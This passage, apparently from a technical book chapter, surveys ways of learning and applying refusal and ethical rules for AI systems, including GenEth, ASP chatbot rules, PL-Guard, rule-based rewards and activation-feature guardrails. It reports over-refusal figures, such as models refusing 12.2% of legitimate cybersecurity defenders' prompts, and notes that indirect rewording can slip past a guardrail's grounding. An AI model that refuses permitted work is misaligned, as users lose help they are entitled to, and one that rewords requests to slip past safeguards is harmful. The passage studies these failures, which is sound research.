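Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, later built GenEth, a tool for other dilemmas (Anderson and Anderson, 2014). An ethicist enters a case with two possible actions, states which is better, and scores whatever features seem relevant. GenEth has no fixed list of features. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, it reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature or use a finer scale.

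One of their examples is about a car that can take control from its driver. For each feature, the table gives the better action's score minus the worse action's score.

| Case | Better action | Avoiding collision | Staying in lane | Driver's autonomy | Keeping to speed limit | Preventing harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | leave control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
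| 2. Driver keeps leaving the lane, with nothing ahead | take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to a hospital with a passenger | leave control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale, with a vehicle close behind | take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5. Driver greatly exceeds the limit for no apparent reason | take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver has not braked for a person ahead | take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

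In case 5, taking control scores −1 for autonomy and +2 for speed, while leaving the driver in control scores +1 and −2. The differences are −2 and +4, and reversing their signs gives the matching negative example.

GenEth begins with a principle that accepts every example, then raises the minimum differences until the principle excludes all the negative ones. If it loses a positive example on the way, it adds another clause, in a form of covering search. From these six cases it learned that one action is preferable to another if any of the following holds:

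- staying in lane is at least 1;
- avoiding collision is at least 1;
- preventing harm is at least 1;
- keeping to the speed limit is at least 1 and preventing harm is at least −1;
- staying in lane, autonomy, speed limit and preventing harm are all at least −1.

The clause about speed comes from two cases. It covers case 5, where the difference is 4 for speed and 0 for harm. Its limit on harm comes from case 3. Taking control from the driver on the way to hospital would improve speed by 2, so a clause about speed alone would have recommended it. But it would also worsen harm by 2, a difference of −2, which is below the limit of −1. (The paper's text swaps the numbers of the last two clauses, but the scores show which cases they cover.) Someone defending or disputing a decision made under this clause could go back to these two cases.

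The clause also covers much more than those cases. GenEth selects the most general principle that fits, so the minimum difference for speed is 1, although the driver in case 5 was far over the limit and scored 4. If an ethicist gave a mildly speeding driver +1 for taking control and −1 for leaving it, the difference would be 2, and the car would take control from that driver too.

Clauses can also conflict on new cases. Suppose one action keeps the car in its lane but hits an object, while the other avoids the object by leaving the lane. The first clause ranks staying in the lane higher and the second ranks avoiding the collision higher, so the principle ranks each action above the other. No training case involved a conflict between these two duties. Anderson and Anderson accept that six cases leave out many such interactions and expect further cases to refine the principle.

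GenEth uses ILP, but its clauses only set minimum values for a list of features, which a table can hold. They contain no relations between people or objects, and Anderson and Anderson say the domain does not seem to need the more expressive logic. Weights can also fit the six driving cases, since weights of 0 for collision, 2 for lane, 1 for autonomy, 1 for speed and 2 for harm put the better action first in all six. The advantage of the clauses here is that a person can trace them to particular cases.

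### What the Ethical Turing Test measured

Anderson and Anderson used GenEth in medication reminders, the treatment dilemma from MedEthEx, search and rescue, and driving. To evaluate the resulting principles, they ran what they called an "Ethical Turing Test", in which five ethicists each chose an action in 28 dilemmas. The ethicists' answers matched the system's in 123 of 140 cases, or about 88%, and a majority agreed with it in every dilemma.

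One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 questions, about 85%. A bigger problem is that 60% of the dilemmas were training cases. The principles fit those by design, so agreement on them shows only that other ethicists accept the training labels, not that the principles work on new cases. In the driving domain, only two of the eight questions were new. The four domains together had about 11 new dilemmas, too few to estimate how often the principles would be wrong.

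The ethicists also read descriptions in ordinary language, while the system worked from scores already assigned. Anderson and Anderson believe they could improve the result by rewording the questions to reflect the relevant features more pointedly. This would probably raise agreement, but by telling the ethicists which features to consider, when one thing worth testing is whether they would pick the same features themselves.

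### Rules with exceptions for a customer-service chatbot

The Andersons' principles compare two actions, whereas Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, judge a single answer to a customer against a company's code of conduct. Such codes require honesty or accuracy without specifying what that means in a particular exchange, and the researchers try to learn the missing detail from labelled exchanges.

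They write their rules in answer set programming (ASP), a logic language. In ASP, "not relevant" holds whenever nothing shows that the answer is relevant, whereas "not O" in the bank's table meant that staff had looked at the request and found O to be false. An ASP rule can therefore apply by default until a new fact cancels its conclusion, which is known as non-monotonic reasoning. Dyoub and colleagues chose ASP because ethical rules usually have exceptions. For example, a rule against lying might allow a lie when telling the truth would violate another duty.

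In their main example, a customer asks about a product and the employee replies that it is environmentally friendly. This has no bearing on the question, and the employee says it only to win the sale. The trainer labels the answer unethical. An ILP program called XHAIL received this answer, two more like it, and two acceptable ones. For each unethical answer, it listed all the permitted facts that were true of it and replaced the particular answer with a variable. It then removed conditions that it did not need, and produced this rule:

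an answer is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan and is not relevant.

The rule is sensible, but the five examples don't establish it. All three unethical answers use a sensitive slogan and are irrelevant, while both acceptable answers are relevant and use no such slogan, so either condition alone would separate the two groups. Dyoub and colleagues describe XHAIL as preferring rules with fewer conditions, so it is unclear why the system kept both. To show that relevance matters, the trainer would have needed an acceptable answer with a sensitive but relevant slogan. The bank had the same problem when case 101 was missing.

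Dyoub and colleagues also learned a relational rule about confidentiality, specifically about giving one client's information to another who is not authorised to receive it. A third learned rule is about disparaging a competitor, even truthfully. The researchers wrote a fourth rule by hand, which makes it unethical to give a customer incorrect information.

*A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021) describes a prototype that uses the slogan rule to monitor a chat. When the chatbot calls ProductX environmentally friendly, the prototype classifies the answer as unethical and sends a warning, because nothing in its knowledge base shows that the slogan is relevant. Adding the fact that it is relevant removes the classification without any relearning. By default, then, missing information counts against the answer.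 A refusal rule of the same form would refuse whenever nobody had recorded an exception, which could cause a good deal of over-refusal.

XHAIL has to relearn its rules from the whole collection whenever a new case arrives. To avoid this, *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) used ILED, a program that revises its existing rules, on a sequence of six exchanges. The first advertised a product as a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence, and the trainer labelled it unethical. ILED's first rule classified every answer as unethical. The second exchange included supporting evidence and was labelled acceptable, so ILED narrowed the rule to answers without such evidence. The third, labelled unethical, told customers that without the product they would become fat, which exploited their emotions and spread a false belief. The fourth exploited emotions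 without spreading a false belief, and the trainer accepted it. After that, ILED had one rule against unsupported claims and another against spreading false beliefs.

A rule that fits the fourth exchange cannot forbid exploiting emotions in every case. Yet Dyoub and colleagues also write that evoking fear or sadness to manipulate customers is unethical. If the bank found a conflict like this between its labels and its stated policy, it would have to decide which to correct.

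These demonstrations report how the rules were derived and that learning took seconds, but they don't measure how often the rules misjudge new answers. Dyoub and colleagues tested the 2021 prototype on "a very small set of examples", and its translator can turn only simple sentences into logic. *Towards Practical Ethics for AI* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2026) proposes a broader framework for deriving ethical rules from experience and illustrates it with medical case studies.

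### Do the experts agree?

Anderson and colleagues state that their method can learn a principle only as far as ethicists agree on the answers. Anderson and Anderson defend this limit, arguing that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. They expect consensus in many of the areas where machines will work, because people agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. Where ethicists disagree, entering the case in GenEth should show whether they differ about which features matter, how strongly each is present, or how much weight each deserves.

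Their own test gives this expectation mixed support. All five ethicists agreed with the system in 17 of the 28 dilemmas. Anderson and Anderson count the other 11 as consensus too, because a majority agreed, but requiring unanimity would exclude about two fifths of the dilemmas. The ethicists disagreed most about the treatment dilemma. In 2006, the MedEthEx team chose medicine partly because they thought its ethicists agreed more than those in other areas of applied ethics. By 2014, the Andersons described the same treatment dilemma as so sensitive that a system was unlikely to handle it.

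Experts who agree on verdicts can still produce different rules if they disagree about the features. Suppose a second ethicist also thinks the driver speeding to hospital should keep control, but scores harm as 0 for both actions because a hospital destination doesn't prove an emergency. The limit on harm would then no longer protect this driver, and GenEth would have to raise the minimum for speed, to 3 for example. The two ethicists would have given identical verdicts on all six cases, but only the first one's rule would take control from the mildly speeding driver.

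Dyoub and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure the importance of duties on a scale from −2 to 2. They use yes-or-no facts instead, but a person still has to decide whether a slogan is "sensitive" or "relevant", and two trainers might decide differently. A company, unlike a panel of ethicists, can settle a disputed point of policy by choosing an answer. Its staff must then apply that choice consistently, and labellers often disagree.

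The Andersons' restriction leaves contested cases without a rule. MedEthEx can leave a difficult decision to its user because it only gives advice. An assistant has to act on a contested request, because not replying has the same effect as refusing.

Restricting the training cases to agreed ones also does not keep the learned rule within the area of consensus. GenEth's general clauses give verdicts on many cases that no ethicist has judged, including some that ethicists might dispute. Anderson and Anderson call such verdicts provisional, but a clause applies to these cases in the same way as to the agreed ones. Keeping a rule from covering contested requests would require recording those requests in the bank as well and checking the rule against them.

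## How can rules be applied to requests in free text?

In the machine-ethics systems, people supplied the facts. An ethicist scored each driving case, and a trainer recorded whether a slogan was relevant. An assistant receives only text, so the bank's program has to decide whether R, O and P are true of the message before it can apply "refuse if (R and O) or (R and P)". This step is called grounding. For "Should I move my savings into the Alder Growth Fund?", the program should produce R = 1, O = 1 and P = 1, and the rule then gives "refuse".

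Searching for particular words is rarely enough. A list of the bank's funds would help a lot in detecting P, but "should" appears both in requests for advice and in questions such as "When should I expect my statement?" The systems described here use a language model instead. Some ask it whether each predicate holds, and others examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

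### Asking a model about each predicate

PL-Guard, the guardrail that Chatterji and colleagues built, takes the first approach. It checks a request together with an answer, so the assistant's model (Phi-3, with 14 billion parameters) first drafts an answer. For each predicate, the same model then receives the request, the draft and a description of the predicate, for example that the draft refuses to help, and must reply "True" or "False".

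The program does not use the reply itself. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and PL-Guard needs only two of them:

probability of the predicate = probability of "True" / (probability of "True" + probability of "False").

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.54 to "True" and 0.06 to "False", and spreads the other 0.40 over other words. The predicate then has a probability of 0.54/(0.54 + 0.06) = 0.9. Recording only the answer "True" would lose the difference between a probability of 0.9 and one of 0.51.

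These probabilities go to ProbLog, a logic programming language for reasoning with uncertain facts. Each basic rule in PL-Guard combines a predicate about the request with one about the draft. Under the simplest rule, a draft is an over-refusal if it refuses a request that mentions a sensitive topic harmlessly. For "How do I blow up a balloon?", the model gave a probability of 0.621 to the harmless context and 0.867 to the refusal. ProbLog treats the two facts as independent and multiplies their probabilities, which gives a probability of about 0.54 that the draft is an over-refusal.

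PL-Guard then compares the rules with a threshold of 0.5:

- If any rule for unsafe compliance is above 0.5, it recommends refusing or rewriting the draft.
- If none is, but a rule for over-refusal is above 0.5, it recommends answering helpfully.
- Otherwise it recommends keeping the draft.

The balloon question falls under the second condition, and the user got an answer. The last step is less certain than the logic because the assistant's model writes the final reply and may not follow the recommendation in its prompt.

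The program looks at each rule separately so that it doesn't refuse when no single rule has much support. The main version has eight rules for unsafe compliance. If each had a probability of only 0.1, and they were independent, the chance that at least one held would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 0.57. A guardrail that used this combined probability would refuse.

Multiplying the probabilities of a rule's predicates makes longer refusal rules harder to trigger at the same threshold. If two predicates each have a probability of 0.7, both are more likely true than false, but their product is 0.49, so the rule does not apply at a threshold of 0.5. A rule with three predicates would need almost 0.8 for each. The product also underestimates the chance that both predicates hold when they tend to be true together. With 0.7 for each, the real chance could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7.

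The scores are not calibrated, as Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge, so a predicate scored at 0.7 may be true much more or less often than 70% of the time. An operator would do better to set the threshold using labelled cases than to assume it should be 0.5.

### PL-Guard on XSTest

The 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in the PL-Guard test come from the XSTest benchmark. Many of the safe ones use alarming words in an innocent sense, like the question about the balloon. All four systems, including the judge, used Phi-3. The judge read the draft and the whole written policy and gave a single verdict.

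| System | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts complied with | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 5 (2.0%) | 44 (22.0%) | 12.3 |
| policy in the prompt | 83 (33.2%) | 0 (0.0%) | 14.8 |
| model as judge | 13 (5.2%) | 12 (6.0%) | 33.4 |
| PL-Guard | 36 (14.4%) | 1 (0.5%) | 30.4 |

PL-Guard prevented 11 more unsafe answers than the judge but refused 23 more safe prompts. On XSTest, it is the better choice if an unsafe answer is more than about twice as bad as an over-refusal. But 44% of the prompts in XSTest are unsafe. If only one in fifty of the bank's requests were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, PL-Guard would refuse about 90 more safe requests per thousand than the judge and prevent about one more unsafe answer. It would then be the better choice only if an unsafe answer were more than about 80 times as bad as an over-refusal.

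The size of the difference also depends on the scorer, which for these figures was the language model Qwen3.5. A cruder check for phrases such as "I'm sorry" gave over-refusal rates of 34.0% for PL-Guard and 15.2% for the judge, and unsafe compliance rates of 0% and 38.5%, respectively. PL-Guard was stricter under both methods.

Chatterji and colleagues also varied the number of predicates. With 4, PL-Guard refused 41 safe prompts and complied with 4 unsafe ones. With 8, the counts were 40 and 3, and with 16 they were 36 and 1. Going to 24 changed neither count. Using more predicates seems to help up to a point, but the total improvement is only eight prompts. The main results come from the 16-predicate version, which tied for best on these same prompts, so they may be slightly optimistic.

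Separate grounding lets a person trace a mistake to its source. In one example, a user asked how to obtain another person's official record, a request XSTest labels unsafe. The model gave a probability of only 0.060 to "the request is harmful" and 0.107 to "the draft gives harmful instructions". The rule for unsafe compliance therefore came to 0.006, and PL-Guard kept a draft that directed the user to the relevant government office. The logic was correct given these probabilities. Chatterji and colleagues suggest adding predicates about other people's records and the user's authority to see them, though they note that the answer was arguably safe.

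### What learning from cases would replace

Chatterji and colleagues wrote PL-Guard's policies, predicates and rules by hand with help from GPT-5.5, then checked them. If the rules were learned from labelled cases instead, people would still have to choose the predicates, and the grounding, the ProbLog calculation and the threshold could stay as they are.

The bank could run the grounding model over requests it has already decided to produce a table with a row for each request and a column for each predicate. After the bank converts the probabilities to ones and zeros, the table can be used as input to RIPPER or CORELS.

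It is better to fill in the table with the model's values than by hand, even though staff know the right ones, because the rule will later have to work with the model's values, including its mistakes. If the model often marks O as false when a question does concern the user's own money, a rule learned from the staff's table will depend on O as if it were reliable. An algorithm given the model's values can find that O is a poor guide and rely on other predicates. The drawback is that the rule is then fitted to one model's mistakes, so the bank may have to learn it again when it changes models.

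OpenAI had already fitted part of such a system to data in 2024. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, the propositions about answers are predicates, and a language model acting as grader judges each one. As in PL-Guard, the program takes the probabilities of two replies, here "yes" and "no". It also multiplies the probabilities of several propositions to estimate whether an answer belongs to a class such as "ideal". Between 18 and 23 of these numbers enter the reward, depending on how the assistant should respond:

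total reward = usual reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ.

Each φ is a probability and each w is a weight. The researchers fitted the weights on about 6,700 prompts with four answers each. For every pair in which answer a ranks above answer b, the loss is max(0, 1 + reward of b − reward of a), which is zero only if a scores at least one point more than b. About 300 prompts per response type were enough because there were so few weights.

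This is only partly learning from cases. A language model generated the answers, some with deliberate flaws, and they were ranked using the written rules. People had therefore already decided the policy, and the data determined only how much each proposition should count.

The same work shows how much grounding depends on the grader. The researchers compared four sizes of model on 518 hand-labelled answers. The smallest judged 43.8% of the propositions correctly, which is worse than random guessing. The next two reached 68.1% and 74.8%, and the largest, comparable in size to GPT-4, reached 93.6%. The researchers had used the same answers to improve the grader's prompts, so accuracy on new answers may be lower. Assistants trained with larger graders over-refused less. The researchers also chose a grader trained only to be helpful, because it was more precise at labelling prohibited content.

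### Reading features inside the model

A language model may represent something about a request internally even if nobody asks it about the request. Its activations are hard to interpret directly because each number contributes to many concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a long list of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features respond to a recognisable subject. A program can choose a threshold for such a feature and define a predicate that is true when the feature's value exceeds it.

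Aswal and Hudelot (2025) compared several simple rules over such predicates in *LLMSymGuard*, a system they later renamed ConceptGuard. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, as it read 1,500 harmful prompts. Of the autoencoder's 8,192 features, 473 were active often enough to be useful. Most of those responded to punctuation or stock phrases, including one that responded to the word "here" in the opening that the researchers had put on every prompt. The remaining 134 had a meaningful subject, such as crime and evading the police.

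They then tested five rules on 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. A feature *fires* when it passes its threshold on a token, which is a word or part of a word that the model processes in one step.

| Block the prompt if | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| all 134 features fire | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| any feature fires | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| at least 8 features fire | 82.8% | 41.2% |
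| there are at least 10 firings in total | 70.0% | 23.6% |
| at least 8 features fire on the same token | 78.8% | 21.6% |

A rule that requires every feature blocks nothing, and one that requires at least one feature blocks almost everything. Counting features works better, particularly when they have to fire together. The paper gives the same formula for the third and fourth rules, so the difference between them may come only from the change from 8 to 10.

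Even the best rule blocked more than a fifth of the harmless prompts. Llama's own safety training blocked 1.6% of them but stopped only 21.6% of the harmful ones. Aswal and Hudelot designed the form of each rule by hand and searched for the thresholds that gave the best results. They don't mention using a separate set of prompts for this search, so the figures may overstate how well the rules work.

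More selective rules do better. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks features while the assistant writes its answer and holds the answer back until the check is complete. The system uses published feature sets for Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. The Qwen set has 163,840 features, but the six rules for that model use only 15 of them. A rule applies if a required share of its features pass their thresholds at any point.

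An automated search chose the features and thresholds that separated activations on harmful prompts of one category from activations on harmless prompts. These rules therefore came from labelled examples, although the labels were categories of harm rather than an operator's decisions to refuse.

The system allows an operator to switch each rule on or off. The cybercrime rule for Qwen applied to 89% of cybercrime prompts, 27% of prompts about other illegal activity and 2% of XSTest's safe prompts. On its own, it cut the share of cybercrime prompts that led to a harmful answer from 46.5% to 1.0%, while false refusals on XSTest rose from 0.8% to 2.7%. The rules for Gemma were less precise. Its rule on chemical and biological harm reduced harmful answers in that category only from 46.3% to 25.9%, and its rule on illegal activity applied more often to chemical and biological prompts than to its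 own. (A much-improved overall result in the same paper, in which harmful answers fell from 39.4% to 3.3%, comes from classifiers trained on the activations, not from these rules.)

An operator can also test a rule before using it. A rule depends only on the highest value each of its features reaches, so one recorded run with no rules in force is enough to calculate what any combination of rules would have refused. Zhang and colleagues checked these calculations against the real system on 2,556 requests for each model, and the two agreed every time. The search for features may have used some of the test prompts, but leaving those out changed how often the category rules applied by at most 6 percentage points.

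Reading features is fast because the assistant computes its activations anyway. The system kept at least 96% of normal speed, whereas PL-Guard took about two and a half times as long as the base model. But an operator needs access to the model's internals, and needs new features and thresholds for each model.

The choice of predicates is also more limited, because a feature has to exist already, whereas PL-Guard can use any predicate that a person can describe. The researchers did find features for requests that an operator might prohibit for its own reasons. Two rules for each model, one about the text of books and one about song lyrics, together refused 94% to 97% of 74 such requests. The bank would have to find out whether a model has an equally clear feature for "concerns the user's own money".

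### How grounding errors combine

Rules usually need several predicates, and the program can get any of them wrong. If it gets each predicate right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets both predicates in a two-predicate rule right about 90% of the time (0.95²). It would get all four right about 81% of the time (0.95⁴), and all 16 of PL-Guard's right 44% of the time.

A wrong predicate does not always lead to a wrong decision. If a request asks for a recommendation about both the user's own money and a named fund, the bank's rule refuses it even if the program misses one of the last two facts. With 95% accuracy on R, O and P, all three are right in about 86% of cases, but the decisions are right more often than that:

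| True pattern (R O P) | Correct decision | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 | refuse | 5.2% |
| 1 1 0 or 1 0 1 | refuse | 9.5% |
| 1 0 0 | answer | 9.3% |
| 0 1 1 | answer | 5.0% |
| 0 1 0 or 0 0 1 | answer | 4.8% |
| 0 0 0 | answer | 0.5% |

The average over the eight patterns is 6.1%. The risk is highest for the patterns 110, 101 and 100, because an error in either of two predicates would change the decision. For the £10,000 question (110), those predicates are R and O, and for the book question (100), they are O and P.

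These small percentages matter more when few requests should be refused. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests resemble the one about the £10,000 (pattern 110), and the other 980 are questions about spending or a fund's fee (010 or 001). The program would correctly refuse about 18 requests and wrongly refuse about 47, so most of its refusals would be wrong.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful. One model usually grounds all the predicates from the same text, so one misunderstanding can affect several of them. In the case of the official record, PL-Guard's model gave low scores to both the harmful request and the harmful instructions. Features can also overlap. Aswal and Hudelot found that 131 of their 134 features responded strongly to the same broad category, illegal and dangerous activities, so eight of them firing together may be closer to one piece of evidence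 than to eight.

Errors that occur together can raise or lower accuracy. If they always coincided, four predicates would all be right 95% of the time. In the worst case, where they never coincide, the figure would be 80%, only slightly below the 81% for independent errors. But coinciding errors remove the protection that alternatives in a rule provide. For pattern 111, if the program misses O whenever it misses P, the chance of a wrong decision rises from 5.2% to 9.8%.

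Some requests are also much harder to ground than others. An average accuracy of 95% could mean 99% on the nine tenths of requests that are plainly worded and 59% on the tenth that are indirect. All four predicates would then be right for about 96% of the plain requests but 12% of the indirect ones. A customer who rewords a refused question indirectly, as in "My sister swears by the Alder Growth Fund. Thoughts?", may then get the advice that the bank meant to withhold.

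## What happens when no rule separates the two classes?

Even if the bank's program grounds every request correctly, its rule can still make mistakes, because staff labelled only one sample question per pattern and customers send many different requests with the same pattern. "Should I use my savings to pay off my credit card?" asks for a recommendation about the user's own money and names no product, so it has the same pattern, 110, as the question about the £10,000. The staff want the assistant to answer it, since paying off a card is not an investment. But any rule built from R, O and P gives the same result for both questions, so it will be wrong about one of them.

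### The error that no rule can avoid

A *mixed-label region* is a group of cases that the predicates cannot tell apart and that carry both labels. The *refusal rate* of a region, η, is the share of its cases whose correct label is "refuse". A rule makes one decision for the whole region. If it refuses, it is wrong on a share 1 − η of the cases, and if it answers, it is wrong on a share η. The better decision is therefore wrong on the smaller of the two shares. To get the total for all requests, multiply this by Pr(z), the share of requests that fall in region z, and add up the regions:

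unavoidable error = sum over regions z of Pr(z) × min(η, 1 − η).

Kim and colleagues use the product for a single region to show where LiSA gains most from narrower rules.

Suppose the bank now has a log of 1,000 requests with correct labels. Region 110 holds 100 of them, and the other seven regions are not mixed. Staff propose a new predicate, D, which is true when the request is about paying off debt.

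| Region | Should be refused | Should be answered | Better decision | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 70 | 30 | refuse | 30 |
| 110, not about debt | 68 | 2 | refuse | 2 |
| 110, about debt | 2 | 28 | answer | 2 |

Without D, the unavoidable error is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and all 30 errors are over-refusals. With D, the unavoidable error falls to 0.07 × 2/70 + 0.03 × 2/30 = 0.004. The new rule is "refuse if (R and O and not D) or (R and P)". It still wrongly refuses a customer who asks whether to take cash or a card on holiday, and it wrongly answers one who asks whether to stop paying into a pension and clear the mortgage first.

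Splitting a region can never raise the unavoidable error, because a rule can always make the old decision in both parts. It lowers the error only if the parts call for different decisions. Suppose the predicate "mentions an amount" had split region 110 into 40 refusals with 5 answers, and 30 refusals with 25 answers. It would tell the bank something, since the share of answers is 11% in one part and 45% in the other. But refusing is still better in both parts, so the rule would make the same 30 errors. (The predicate could still help the bank choose which requests to pass to a person.)

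### Finding the cause

There are four possible reasons why no rule separates the two classes, and each has its own remedy. To find out which one applies, the bank can look for requests with identical patterns but opposite labels, then ask several people to label them again.

| Cause | What the bank would find | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The rule language is too weak | No two cases with the same pattern have different labels | Enlarge the language |
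| Information is missing | People agree with one another and with the original labels | Add a predicate |
| Some labels are random errors | People agree with one another but not with some original labels | Collect more labels |
| People disagree about the standard | Each person repeats their own earlier label, but people differ | Decide the standard |

For example, no single conjunction separates the two classes using the bank's original eight questions. But if no pattern of answers has both labels, some rule always fits, because the bank could list every refused pattern separately. Learning from a larger set of possible rules requires more cases, though.

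If the same pattern appears with both labels, enlarging the rule language won't help, because even a full list of patterns would contain a contradiction. In a real log, there may also be several reasons why no rule separates the classes, so the bank should check region by region.

### The same words for different purposes

In cybersecurity, the missing information is often the purpose of a request. A defender who has found malware on a server and an attacker who wants to use it may both ask how the malware survives a restart. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 prompts from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender, so the correct label was always "answer". Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts, with evasive or generic replies counted as refusals.

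Refusals were most common in work that involves thinking like an attacker. The models refused 34.3% of requests about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about hardening systems (closing their weaknesses), but none of those about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts.

An obvious predicate to add is "the user claims to be authorised", though the models refused 21.8% of prompts with such a claim and 11.6% of those without one. When the researchers reworded refused prompts to remove the claim, the refusal rate for those tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be due to chance, because a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it on a second attempt.

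Even a model that gave such claims their proper weight couldn't rely on them, because an attacker can type the same sentence. A more useful predicate would use information from outside the message, such as a role the operator has verified for the user's account. Campbell and colleagues point out that authorisation in real security work is explicit and auditable, so this information often exists, but the assistant doesn't receive it.

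The study has no prompts from attackers, so it can't estimate η and therefore can't show how much error is unavoidable without that information. If one in a hundred requests with a certain wording comes from an attacker, refusing them all means 99 over-refusals for each attacker stopped. If most of them come from attackers, refusing them all causes fewer errors than answering them all. The wording is the same in both cases, so an operator needs to know who its users are before it can choose.

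### Predicates that fit only the training cases

With enough added predicates, the bank can separate any training cases that are not exact duplicates, even if the predicates have nothing to do with its policy. Suppose it adds ten such predicates, such as whether the message has an even number of letters, and each is true for a random half of requests. They divide region 110 into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, so most of its 100 requests will have a pattern to themselves. A rule that gives each pattern its label in the log, and refuses any pattern not in the log, would make about 2 errors on these 100 requests instead of 30.

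On the next 100 requests in the region, the same rule would make about 31 errors. Most of these requests would have patterns not in the log, so the rule would refuse them as before. The others would get the label of an old request they resemble only by chance. The unavoidable error calculated from the training cases would seem to fall to about 0.002, lower than with the debt predicate, even though the ten predicates are worthless.

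The debt predicate is much more convincing. Of the 30 debt questions in the log, 28 should be answered, compared with about 9 if debt had nothing to do with the correct label. Staff who read those requests while wording the predicate should still test it on requests they have not seen.

Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, shows that a superficial rule can match most human labels yet miss important differences between cases. The benchmark has 156 scenarios in which an AI agent might act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. After reading them, Pochampally wrote a short rule that looks for 29 words and phrases. It matched the majority human label in 69.1% of scenarios, better than eight of the ten language models tested. The benchmark also includes 48 pairs of scenarios designed to differ in one important feature, such as whether the user can undo a deletion. The rule's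 decision changed in only 9 of these pairs (19%), while the models' decisions changed in 46% to 71%.

Pochampally built the rule as a counterexample, but a learning algorithm could produce a similar rule by accident. The bank could test for this with its own pairs of messages, such as two that are identical except that one is about a loan and the other about a fund. If the decision never changes within a pair, the rule isn't using the difference, but a change doesn't prove that either decision is right.

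### When people disagree about the standard

The formula for unavoidable error assumes that each request has a correct label. But when three computer-science students labelled Pochampally's scenarios, they all agreed on 79, split two to one on 70, and each chose a different label on the other 7. Their agreement on the simpler question of whether the agent should act at all was 0.543, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

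Some of the disagreement was about policy. In 12 scenarios, the user had asked for something narrower than the action the agent proposed. For instance, the user had asked for a review of the calendar, and the agent was about to move a meeting. The students cast 19 of their 36 votes for acting. With votes so evenly divided, the majority label for such a scenario may depend on which three people labelled it.

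Experts do not necessarily agree with each other more than non-experts do. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used the same instructions and scoring guide, but their reliability was between 0.087 and 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong answer could do the most harm.

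The differences were also consistent. On some qualities, two psychiatrists' average scores differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each explained a coherent approach. One put safety first, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to the person's culture. An average of their scores may not represent anyone's view. With only three raters, the study doesn't show how common such differences are among psychiatrists, but it does show that training and a shared guide may not remove them.

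In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked a much larger group, 100 people, to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ratings varied most for prompts of medium to fairly high harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. The researchers chose many borderline prompts, so ordinary requests would probably cause less disagreement. People who had experienced more online abuse tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people lower ones. But personal traits and their combinations explained only about 7% of the variation in ratings, so the bank could not predict a colleague's labels well from a personal profile.

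If no rule separates the two classes, the bank can learn from examining the labels themselves. Suppose one compliance officer counts debt questions as investment advice, because the money used to repay a debt could have gone into a fund, and another officer does not. The predicate "the first officer labelled this" would separate the two classes perfectly, but the assistant cannot use it because a new request has no label yet. The bank can still use it to see where the conflict comes from.

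Oesterling and colleagues find such conflicts by comparing the rules they learn from different labellers. They tested the method on two artificial labellers, a language model told to treat weapons as safe and the same model told to treat drugs as safe, and it found the difference between them. With human raters, it revealed a gap in the policy. The instructions did not make clear how to label answers in which the assistant changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Some raters marked such answers unsafe, while the experts labelled them safe.

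More labels would not settle it either. A majority vote gives every case a label, but Oesterling and colleagues warn that it can hide minority views. They suggest adding the rules unique to under-represented groups to the majority's rules. Because each of their rules can only mark more text as unsafe, a refusal policy built this way would refuse whatever any group objected to, and over-refusal could grow with every group added. The bank would do better to decide whether debt questions count as investment advice, write the decision down, and relabel the old cases to match.

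### Random errors and biased labels

Random errors do less damage. Suppose staff know the standard but sometimes press the wrong button, with the same probability ρ for every request. A rule disagrees with a recorded label either when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label is wrong. If e is the rule's true error, then

disagreement = e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e.

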